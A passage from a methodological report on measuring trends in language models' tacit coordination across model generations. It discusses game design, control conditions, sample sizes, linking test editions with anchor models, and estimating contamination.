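| Phi-4 to its reasoning version | 0.69 to 0.59 | 0.65 to 0.74 | 0.28 to 0.24 |

Google's newer model was better at both matching and differing, which a stronger shared bias can't explain. Anthropic's newer model matched 13 points more often when told to coordinate, but it also matched 18 points more often when simply asked to pick, so its higher matching score is not evidence of better coordination. OpenAI's newer model improved mainly at differing.

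The models in each of the first three pairs differ in more than generation. Gemini went from a Flash model to a Pro one, Claude from Haiku to the larger Sonnet, and OpenAI's pair from a general model to a small reasoning one. The last pair keeps the underlying model and adds training in reasoning. That training raised matching by 9 points, even though agreement under "pick" fell by 10. Some of the gains in the Google and OpenAI pairs could therefore come from reasoning, although reasoning had no effect on GPT-oss-120B.

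### Two informal experiments

For *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a blogger asked five reasoning models from different companies to match one another on 75 short prompts such as "An island". On average, GPT-5 matched 1.84 of the four other models and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 1.64. All five models were current at the time, so the experiment doesn't show a trend. Scores from a later round would be hard to compare with these, because replacing one model could change the scores of the other four even if their answers stayed the same. The experiment also had no control condition, and a commenter objected that the models might only share a bias. The blogger replied that the models' written reasoning referred to the other players, but agreed that a baseline would be useful.

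*Research update*, a short note on coordination between copies, included a control condition. It reports that step-by-step reasoning begins to help Llama models coordinate at about 70 billion parameters, and that their performance exceeds the control at about 405 billion. These are the two largest sizes in the Llama 3.1 series, so the second threshold could lie anywhere between them. Some models also reasoned in the condition meant to exclude reasoning. The apparent effect of size is another reason not to compare a small old model with a large new one.

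### The trend claims compared

The table covers claims about model generations and claims about size or reasoning, which people could mistake for trends across generations. It includes the comparison drawn from Ballestero and colleagues' data, although they make no such claim. None of the studies rules out contamination as a cause of the differences.

| Source | Claim | Problems controlled for | Problems left open |
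| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affonso | Models have converged on coordination | Preferences for particular letters or positions, mostly; unreadable replies | Shared bias, copying from earlier rounds, different opponents, wording, no comparison over time |
| Affonso | OpenAI's small models cooperate less | The same, plus size once Mini and Nano are separated | Wording, uneven trial records; measures cooperation only |
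| Affonso | Google's models cooperate more | The same, plus size within the Flash line | Wording, uneven trial records, the reversal in Gemini 3.1 Pro; measures cooperation only |
| De Melo and colleagues | Newer models respond better to payoffs | Different games, scripts or instructions | Size, reasoning and other training changes; measures cooperation only |
| Aharon and colleagues | Larger models bargain better, and more reasoning doesn't help | Differences between releases | Position bias in the focal-point questions, changes between versions |
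| Ballestero and colleagues | Some newer models match and differ better | Shared bias, copying from earlier rounds | Size, reasoning, default temperatures, wording |
| *Research update* | Larger Llama models gain more from reasoning | Agreement without a request to coordinate | Few sizes, unwanted reasoning, changes between versions |

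## What should each round of a repeated coordination test contain?

No comparison so far controls for shared bias, wording, list order and harness errors at the same time. A new test could, because each control is simple to run. A round is one set of models tested over a few weeks with one version of the harness, and testers need a sound design for one round before they can compare rounds.

### One ability, three scores

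Testers should first write down the ability they want to measure. If they want to forecast how teams of copies will perform, they could measure how often two copies of a snapshot choose compatible actions in a one-round game when they can't communicate and each knows its partner is a copy. Limiting games to one round stops players from matching simply by repeating earlier moves.

Each round then gives three scores:

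- Matching: the share of pairs that choose the same option when all options are equally good.
- Anti-coordination: the share of pairs that choose different options when only that earns a reward.
- Risky joint action: the share of pairs in which both players hunt the stag.

Averaging the matching and anti-coordination scores would hide a shared bias. In two-option games, a model that always gives the same answer scores 100% for matching and 0% for anti-coordination, while a model that chooses uniformly at random scores 50% on each. Both models average 50%.

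The anti-coordination games need two versions. In one, nothing tells the copies apart, so with two options they can't succeed more than half the time. In the other, the prompt gives each copy a player number, and a model that uses the numbers can succeed every time. The difference in success rate between the versions measures how well the model uses the cue.

The stag hunts should vary in how much trust they require. In one of Affonso's two versions, the stag is the better bet only if the partner is more than two thirds likely to hunt it. In the other, the threshold is three quarters. A model that hunts the stag in both might be confident in its partner or might just prefer the stag. Testers could instead make a shared stag worth 10, give a lone stag hunter nothing and make a hare worth *h* whatever the partner does. The threshold is then *h*/10, so varying *h* from 1 to 9 covers thresholds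 from 10% to 90%. Testers can then see where each model switches to the hare, which is more informative than its stag rate at a single payoff.

### Games, controls and labels

Most of the games should come from a generator, a program that draws the number of options, the payoffs and the labels at random within set limits. Each round should also include a few standard games with their usual payoffs, scored separately. If a new model improves only on the standard games, it may be recalling them.

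*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends depositing all study materials in a public repository so that other teams can run the same test on later models. For a coordination test, that would risk contamination. As a compromise, testers can publish the game generator but withhold the random seeds, the numbers that determine which games it produces. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private games, a short code that would change if anyone altered them, and release the games when the series ends.

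Every game needs a control condition. For matching and anti-coordination, this is the "pick" question. A stag hunt makes little sense without a partner, so its control uses a machine that hunts the stag with a stated probability. If a hare is worth 6 and the machine hunts the stag 90% of the time, hunting the stag is worth 9 on average. A model that still takes the hare is avoiding risk or miscalculating, so doubts about its partner may not be the cause of its low score in the real game.

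The harness should draw a new order of options for each player in each game and record it. Whether it should also shuffle the options' names depends on the game. In a stag hunt, the payoffs distinguish the actions, so "J" can mean the stag for one player and the hare for the other. In a matching game, the names may be the only thing the players can use to coordinate, so both players must see the same names, in separately shuffled orders.

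### Prompts drawn at random

A change of wording can reverse a comparison between two models, so a single prompt is not enough, however carefully someone chose it. Testers can define a family of payoff-preserving prompts and draw from it at random. Ye and colleagues list many features that could vary, including:

- the format (paragraph, bulleted list or table)
- the order of the instructions
- whether an instruction appears in the user's message or in the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions
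- whether the players are called A and B or Alice and Bob.

Ten cover stories, three formats and two versions of each of the other features would give 240 prompts per game. Each prompt should state the payoffs in numbers, with enough detail that someone who hasn't seen the original game could reconstruct the payoff table. Stories that only hint at the payoffs can accidentally change the game.

Every model should receive the same sample from a family of prompts. The result then applies to the whole family, not just the sample. It still depends on what the family contains, so testers should publish the family's definition before they run any tests.

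### Running the games

The harness should record an unreadable, refused or cut-off reply as missing and keep the raw text, and it must never fill in a move. The harness that Ye and colleagues used did fill in moves, but its logs are a good model because they include the full prompt for each decision, the raw reply and a flag for whether the harness could read the reply, so anyone can remove the filled-in moves.

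If 2% of answers are missing, even by accident, nearly 4% of pairs lack at least one answer. That loss is almost as large as the 5-point difference that a good test should detect. To keep the loss to 1% of pairs, each model can be missing no more than about 0.5% of its answers.

Reasoning budgets have to be large enough for the model that reasons longest, because a limit can hide a real difference without causing any visible errors. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network to test whether a recommendation algorithm made agents more active. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, agents took about 11 actions with or without the algorithm. With a limit of 20, they took 16.9 with the algorithm and 15.6 without. A larger model in the same family then reached the new limit too. Testers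 should expect this to recur with successive generations, so they should run a pilot with each new model and record how many tokens it uses.

Because some newer models don't let users set a temperature, the provider's default may be the only setting that all the models share. Testers can then at least run the older models at several temperatures to see how much temperature affects the results.

A model may also fail because it has misunderstood the rules. To check this, the harness can send two questions about each game in a separate conversation: what a player would earn from a given pair of choices, and which option is best if the partner has already chosen A. Neither question requires the model to predict its partner's choice. Testers should report these results beside the main scores but shouldn't drop the games whose questions a model got wrong. Dropping them would leave a weaker model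 with an easier set of games and could hide an improvement.

Finally, every prompt should use the same sentence to describe the partner, such as "The other player is a copy of you with the same instructions, and neither of you can see the other's answer." If the prompts assign player numbers, the sentence would need to say that the instructions are the same except for the number. It should not name the model, because models are sometimes wrong about their own names and may have read about how the named model plays.

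### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose an older model matches 70% of the time and a newer one 75%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of independent pairs needed per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.70 and *p*₂ = 0.75, *n* is about 1,250 pairs per model. Detecting a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 would take only about 290. A test with 30 pairs per model, which is more than many coordination studies have run per condition, would reliably detect only a rise from 0.70 to about 0.95.

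The pairs of answers in each round must be independent. Aharon and colleagues' 90 answers to a question can form 4,005 pairs, but each answer appears in 89 of them, so these pairs provide far less information than 4,005 independent pairs would.

Pairs that share a prompt aren't fully independent either, because some prompts make matching easier than others. If *m* pairs share each prompt and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of

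1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8 and the test needs about 6,000 pairs per model. The table shows how the total changes with the number of pairs per prompt.

| Pairs per prompt | Pairs needed per model | Different prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 750 |
| 5 | 2,250 | 450 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 26,000 | 260 |

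Testers need at least 250 prompts, however many times they repeat each one. Since a generator can make new prompts with almost no effort, two pairs per prompt is a sensible choice. It keeps the total low and still lets testers estimate the correlation.

A correlation of 0.2 is a plausible assumption. GPT-4's estimated match rates of 70% and 99% in two settings of the stag hunt would give a correlation of about 0.16 if those were the only two prompts. GPT-3.5's rates of 72% and 55% would give about 0.03. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of pairs needed, because a prompt that is hard for both affects them equally. If the prompts' effects on the two models have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 3,500 pairs instead of 6,000. If prompts that help one model tend to hurt the other, it needs more than 6,000.

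The control condition adds the most to the number of answers needed. To test whether the gain from "pick" to "coordinate" has grown by 5 points, testers have to compare four match rates instead of two. If both models match 58% of the time when picking, each condition needs about 2,800 independent pairs. With two pairs per prompt and three scores of similar size, that is roughly 40,000 answers per model. This is cheap for models that answer without reasoning. In a hypothetical example by Dong and colleagues, 45,000 short calls to GPT-4o cost about $11. A model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer would cost far more, so a small research group might have to settle for detecting differences of 10 points.

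### What existing audit schemes would have caught

Researchers have proposed several schemes for auditing or documenting studies of this kind. None was designed for coordination tests, but four cover parts of the design.

TRAILS, the scheme by Ye and colleagues, lists eight categories of things to vary in a simulation's design, such as the model, its memory and who interacts with whom, and five in how the prompt presents an unchanged design. On an accompanying "audit card", researchers state their claim, choose the variations, and register in advance what result would count as preserving the claim. They then report how much the outcome changed and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

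For a trend, the direction of change between two models should stay the same when the scenario changes. The apparent rise in cooperation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have failed this test, because it appeared in a scenario among friends but not in a business meeting. However, TRAILS deliberately leaves out measurement errors, which Ye and colleagues assign to a later stage of evaluation, so a researcher could follow it closely and still use a test harness that records moves the models never made.

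EASE, by Sarangi and colleagues, divides the description of a simulation into environment, agent, simulation engine and evaluation, so that researchers can change one part at a time. In a coordination test, the payoff table would belong to the environment, the snapshot and its prompt to the agent, simultaneous moves to the engine, and the scoring rule to evaluation. The software saves the settings, random seeds and logs of every run. With such a record, readers could have checked whether Sinishaw and colleagues showed both players the same rotation of labels.

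Saved settings don't guarantee the same results. Sarangi and colleagues rebuilt an earlier simulation of echo chambers and closely matched its main result on one type of network. On another, polarisation rose by 0.46 instead of the published 0.94. The original code no longer reproduced the published numbers either. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that random variation and changes on the provider's side may explain this. They also warn that a configuration can be fully documented and still be a bad one.

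Researchers who follow the *GUIDE-LLM* checklist report the exact model version, prompts, token limits and reasoning settings, and explain how they handled malformed answers. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues developed the checklist in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* by polling a panel of experts, with 80 members in the final round, and keeping the 14 items that more than two thirds of them supported. The item on malformed answers might have exposed the moves that Pechon-Elkins and Chun's harness filled in, but only if they had already known about them or a reviewer had asked. An item on the risk that a model has seen the test in training didn't reach the threshold and is optional.

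Completing an item on a form doesn't fix the problem that item covers. The form attached to *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) lists the models and access dates, with the warning that "API aliases may change over time". This is useful, but readers still can't be sure they could test the same model again.

Dong and colleagues' model-usage checklist addresses that problem more directly. For hosted models, it includes the announced retirement date and a plan for what others can use once the model is gone, such as saved outputs or an open-weight substitute. They found neither item in *GUIDE-LLM* or in the checklists of three major AI publishing venues. The plan is more useful than the date because a provider may not have announced a date yet, as with GPT-4o mini in July 2026.

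The table gives my estimate of whether each scheme would have brought five known problems to light.

| Problem | TRAILS | EASE | *GUIDE-LLM* | Model-usage checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording reverses a trend (Lorè and Heydari's settings) | Likely | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Harness fills in missing moves (Pechon-Elkins and Chun) | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |
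| Paper misdescribes the game (Pechon-Elkins and Chun) | Unlikely | Likely | Possibly | Possibly |
| No "pick" condition (Sinishaw and colleagues) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Model withdrawn before anyone adds a control (Hasan and BusiReddyGari) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly |

The fourth row is the most worrying. None of the schemes asks for a "pick" condition, so testers have to add it themselves.

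### The same prompt, or the best prompt for each model?

Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison gives every model the same prompts or the prompt that works best for it. Using the same prompts is simpler and leaves less room for favouritism. A tailored prompt may bring out an ability that a generic one misses. If the shared wording suits newer models better, older ones will look worse than they are.

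The choice of prompt can greatly affect results. Aharon and colleagues tried three prompts on their focal-point questions. Asking for the option most salient to people had little effect, as did asking models to reason through a list of principles. Asking for the most culturally relevant option raised matching to the human level or above. In one of Sarangi and colleagues' simulations, changing GPT-4o mini's instructions altered how distinct its agents sounded by more than the difference between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

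Searching for the best prompt also biases the score upward. Suppose a model matches 70% of the time with every prompt, and a tester tries ten prompts with 100 pairs each. The best-scoring prompt will reach about 77% on average, by luck alone. If an equally good older model was tested with only one prompt, the newer model would seem to have improved by about 7 points. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of games and scoring it on another.

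Coordination tests also have a problem that mathematics tests don't, because both players receive the prompt and it can give them a way to match. "Choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" would produce perfect matching between any two models that can follow instructions. An unrestricted search for prompts would soon find a similar instruction, and the score would then mostly reflect the tester's ingenuity. Even the prompt about culture helps the players match to some extent, since it gives them both the same criterion.

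A prompt tuned for one score may worsen another. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* found that prompt changes that improved agreement with individuals' answers could worsen the fit to the overall distribution. In a coordination test, telling models to choose the most obvious option would probably help them match but make it harder for them to differ.

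I would base the main trend on the shared random sample of prompts and report a best-prompt score as a secondary result. Testers would try the same number of candidate prompts on each model and use that model's best prompt for all three scores. No candidate could name an answer or a rule for choosing one. Testers would need to run the search for the best prompt before the provider retires the model.

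## How can scores from different years be put on one scale?

A coordination test that runs for years can't keep using the same items. Published items end up in training data, and even private ones stop being useful once the best models succeed nearly every time. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, AI benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. Gemini 3.5 Flash has already got perfect scores in most of Sinishaw and colleagues' two-player coordination games. But scores on new items can't be compared directly with scores on old ones. If an old model scores 60% on the old items and its successor scores 60% on harder ones, the successor is better, but the two scores don't show by how much.

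School testing has the same problem. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes it for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of what pupils know. The survey has to change or it becomes outdated, yet measuring progress requires it to stay the same.

### How school tests link their editions

In 1986, NAEP's reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds seemed to drop sharply from their 1984 level. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that NAEP's analysts eventually blamed the test, which reused questions from 1984 but placed them in a different context. They concluded that the true decline was slight. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended using new items for long-term trends only after the items had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

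When a test does have to change, its makers convert scores from one edition to the scale of another, which they call equating. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes the main methods. In the simplest, one group of people takes both editions. If *x* is a score on edition X, the equivalent score on edition Y is

*μ*ʏ + (*σ*ʏ / *σ*x) × (*x* − *μ*x),

where *μ* is the group's mean on each edition and *σ* is its standard deviation. Suppose the group averages 50 on X and 60 on Y, with standard deviations of 10 and 12. A score of 65 on X then corresponds to 78 on Y.

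Different people usually take the two editions, so both groups also answer a shared set of anchor items. Their results on these items show how much the groups differ in ability, and the rest of the score difference comes from the editions. The traditional rule is to use at least 20 anchor items, or 20% of the test. Moses also recommends keeping anchor items in similar positions and checking whether any item has become unusually easy for one group, as it would if it had leaked.

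When NAEP modernised its long-term survey in 2004, it linked the old and new tests by randomly assigning pupils to one or the other, as its *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* explains. In each subject, about 14,000 pupils took the old version and more than 20,000 took the new one. Analysts set the two averages equal, leaving out pupils who had received special accommodations, so the close agreement between the overall averages was largely a result of this method. Subgroup scores are better evidence of whether the link works. Most subgroups did equally well on both versions, but nine-year-old boys scored 4 points lower on the new one in both reading and mathematics. A link that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular group, and the same could happen with a family of models.

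### Models as anchors

Researchers can give a new test to a stored model from 2024, which they can't do with the pupils of 1984. The model hasn't changed, and fatigue and memory of the previous version don't affect its answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, divided benchmarks into sets of at least 100 questions and estimated each set's difficulty separately. They then used the models that had answered every question to link the sets and put the estimates on one scale. They had more than 3,000 models, whereas a coordination series would have far fewer.

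The anchors in a coordination series would be open-weight models. Testers would store each one with its serving software and settings, and rerun it in every round on both old and new items. If an anchor's score on the old items moves by more than chance allows, the harness or the serving software has probably changed. The anchors' scores on the new items show how much harder or easier the new version of the test is.

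Testers need to run each closed model on both the old and new versions of the test before its developer retires it. Some models are available for only a couple of months, so testers can't wait for a retirement notice before they start writing items for the new version.

Anchor models should come from several developers and cover a wide range of scores, because a change in the test may not affect all models equally. When Ye and colleagues changed the persona format, for instance, DeepSeek V3.2 behaved much as before, but GPT-5.2 became far less cooperative. If testers had made that change between rounds with DeepSeek as their only anchor, they would have concluded that it hardly affected scores. A new model that reacted as GPT-5.2 did would then have seemed far less cooperative than its predecessors.

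Linked scores are also comparable only if the tests measure the same ability, which Moses lists as a requirement for equating. A tester who replaces two-player games with five-player games to avoid a ceiling may be starting a new series, however many anchors the tests share. For the same reason, matching, anti-coordination and risky joint action each need their own link.

### A worked example

Suppose two anchor models score 0.60 and 0.80 on the old test and 0.45 and 0.65 on the new one. A new model scores 0.75 on the new test. What would it have scored on the old one?

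Both anchors lost 0.15, so the obvious answer is 0.90. But the same rule would convert a score of 0.90 on the new test to an impossible 1.05. Testers can avoid this by working with log-odds. The log-odds of a score *p* are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

| Model | New test | Log-odds | Old test | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor A | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Anchor B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
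| New model | 0.75 | 1.10 | ? | ? |

The difference in log-odds between the two anchors is 0.82 on the new test and 0.98 on the old one, so each unit on the new test corresponds to about 1.20 units on the old. The new model is 0.48 above anchor B on the new test, so it should be about 0.57 above it on the old test. Its log-odds on the old test would then be 1.96, which corresponds to a score of about 0.88.

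The converted score of 0.88 is less precise than a direct measurement would be. If each of the five known scores comes from 1,250 independent pairs, the 95% interval for the converted score runs from about 0.83 to 0.91. Measuring 0.88 directly with the same number of pairs would give an interval of about 0.86 to 0.90. The method in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) accounts for this by including the link's uncertainty in every converted score. A coordination series should do the same, because an error in the link shifts the scores of all later models.

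If only one anchor is still available, testers can't estimate the slope. They have to assume that it is 1, meaning that the new version changes every model's log-odds by the same amount. Anchor A alone then gives 0.85 for the new model, and anchor B alone gives 0.87. A more serious problem is that the calculation understates the error, because it treats the assumed slope as known. With anchor A alone, the 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.87, narrower than with both anchors. Testers also can't tell whether the remaining anchor reacts unusually to the new version, because they have no second anchor to compare it with.

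Two anchor models are too few to check the link, since a straight line always fits two points perfectly. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimates that a tester would need roughly 23 to 31 anchor models to detect a slope that differs from 1 by 10%. The estimate comes from links with only six or seven models, and fewer would be needed if their scores covered a wider range.

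The choice of scale matters too. For six models tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, Costa found a slope of 0.98 with log-odds but 1.31 with raw scores. Log-odds treat zero as the lowest possible score, but in coordination tests, copies choosing independently among *K* options match at least 1/*K* of the time on average. For short lists, testers should therefore rescale a match rate *p* to (*p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*) before taking log-odds.

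### Estimating contamination with a frozen model

A stored model can also help to estimate contamination, provided that its training ended before the old items became public. Testers run it and a new model on the old items and on fresh ones made by the same recipe. In this example, the gap is the old score minus the fresh one:

| Model | Old items | Fresh items | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
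| New model | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

The frozen model's gap suggests that the old items are slightly easier. Subtracting it from the new model's gap leaves an excess of 0.09, which is the estimate of how much contamination raised the new model's score on the old items. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The frozen model never saw the old items or research about them, and the new model never saw the fresh ones.
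- The old items are easier by the same amount for both models. A calculation with log-odds also gives about 0.09 here, but the two methods can disagree when the models are further apart.
- Each model had the same prompts, settings and harness for both sets of items.
- Nothing except exposure makes the new model favour the old items.

When each score is based on 1,250 independent pairs, the 95% interval for the excess is about 0.04 to 0.14. With 100 pairs, the interval is −0.08 to 0.26, so a test that small can't distinguish heavy contamination from none.

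*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) applied a similar correction to four benchmarks, comparing original questions with paraphrased ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, clean models scored about 0.21 higher on the originals because paraphrasing had made the questions harder for all models. Without clean models for comparison, the gap would have looked like severe contamination.

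They tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the test questions had an average corrected gap of 0.19, compared with −0.01 for two models trained only on legitimate material. The method missed all eight models trained on the paraphrases, but comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on newly written questions revealed that contamination. Newly written questions are also better for coordination tests because a paraphrase can change which option stands out.

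Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination rarely changes the order of models. Among 47 public models, rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997. This supports comparisons between models of one period, but it gives much less support to a trend, because comparing rankings can't detect contamination that all the models share equally. If every model released in 2027 was trained on a test and no model from 2024 was, the ranking of the 2027 models could be correct while the rise in scores since 2024 is inflated.

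It is also hard to find models that could not have seen a benchmark once it has been published. Xiao and Cheng tried to group 12 models by whether they could have seen each of 11 benchmarks, but for 9 of the benchmarks, none of the models was old enough to rule this out. A new series can avoid this problem by storing its anchor models before it publishes any items.

The last assumption in the list is the hardest to check. *Excess Separability* (2026) discusses GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a fresh set written to resemble it. Some models do better on GSM8K, but they may have adapted to its style rather than memorised its problems. A coordination test could also fail to detect adaptation. If a developer trained a model on thousands of games from a public generator, the model's scores would rise on both old and fresh items, so the excess gap would be close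 to zero.

### What other long-running measures have done

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's "time horizon": how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In January 2026, METR increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to a different test harness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software around them, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. These are some of the horizons, in minutes:

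| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (0314 snapshot) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 snapshot) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period from 2023 onwards fell from 165 days to 131, which means about 26% faster growth. The sets of models differed slightly, but most of the change came from the test. Costa compared the two versions using the seven models with published estimates on both, and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Changing all the old estimates by the same percentage would therefore not have linked the two versions.

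METR also fitted a longer trend using old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 196 days with either version, but this is weak evidence that the versions match, because both trends include those three estimates.

METR handled the change of harness more carefully, running five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. These runs let METR estimate the effect of the harness separately from the effect of the new tasks. METR also ran two models on the new tasks in the old harness before their provider withdrew them. Researchers tracking coordination over time would need to do much the same.

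METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still offers both versions and the raw results. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described the correction of a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Such an error affects the slope of a trend, but researchers who kept the data can fix it without access to the old models.

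Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't rerun old models. It combines 41 benchmarks, using models that took several of them as the link, a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability *C* scores

1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D*, where *α* determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set the units, with fixed values of 130 and 150. A retired model keeps its place through the scores it already has. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, since scores near the floor or ceiling reveal little about its position.

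The index's overall results don't seem to depend on which benchmarks it uses. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions between the index and a measure built from other benchmarks. Coordination scores would be harder to combine this way. The index places each model on a single scale, but a shared bias can raise scores on matching tasks and lower them on anti-coordination tasks. Coordination studies also rarely test the same models, which leaves few links between their scores.

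Removing old models from a comparison can change how the remaining ones rank. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site listed 47 models as deprecated but had almost stopped showing another 205 without announcing it. Users' questions were also changing, with the share in English falling from over 80% to nearly 50% in under two years. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, withdrawing one model halfway through altered the final ranking of the others. Another simulation produced wrong rankings when some groups of models were never compared with other groups.

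These simulations show how ratings can go wrong, but they don't measure the error in the Arena's ratings. They are most relevant to cross-play, where a model's score depends on its partners. If every partner changes between rounds, a higher score may mean only that the new partners are easier to match. Keeping some anchors as partners in every round would allow a direct comparison between rounds.

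### Private items or open replication?

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test items private, publishes a leaderboard, and releases only examples that don't count towards the score. The paper acknowledges that this makes results harder to reproduce. Outsiders can't check for badly written items or for harness errors that affect only some prompts. Openness is usually better for a single study, but a series that publishes everything gives later models an advantage.

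Coordination testers can get most of the benefits of both private items and outside checking if they publish their game generator. Another team can then draw its own games, run the open-weight anchors on them and check whether the scores agree within sampling error, without seeing the private items. Agreement wouldn't rule out a flaw in the generator, but others could look for one in the published code.

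Testers could also publish items gradually instead of waiting for the series to end. If each item stays in use for three rounds, consecutive rounds share two thirds of their items, far more than the 20% that school testers recommend. Testers would try out new items for one round before counting them, and would publish retired items with every transcript. Outsiders could then recheck old scores, and the retired items could serve as the "old" set in later contamination estimates.

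Testing a hosted model reveals the test items to its provider, so testers should keep a small reserve of items and run them only on open-weight models, on their own hardware, until a round needs them. Testers can then measure how hard the reserve items are for the anchor models before any provider sees them.

Someone has to hold these items for years. Developers have the money and the retired models, but they have an interest in the results and shouldn't hold items that will be used to test their own models. A university group is more independent, though its funding and staff may not last as long as the series. Non-profit organisations already run comparable measures, but METR says limited capacity sometimes leads it to skip a release. A public body may be better placed to continue for decades, as NAEP has. One such body, the UK AI Security Institute, developed Inspect, the open-source harness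 that METR now uses.

A sensible arrangement would have a public body or non-profit hold the items, while a second organisation kept a sealed copy and independently reran the anchors. Developers could contribute money and brief access to retired models without controlling the items or the results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a partial precedent. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product and publishes the code.

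The reruns need not cost much. If each of 25 anchors gives 40,000 short answers on each of two versions, the total is 2 million answers, which would cost roughly $500 at the price in Dong and colleagues' example. Long reasoning would raise the cost, and paying staff to write items, check transcripts and keep old software running would cost far more than the reruns.
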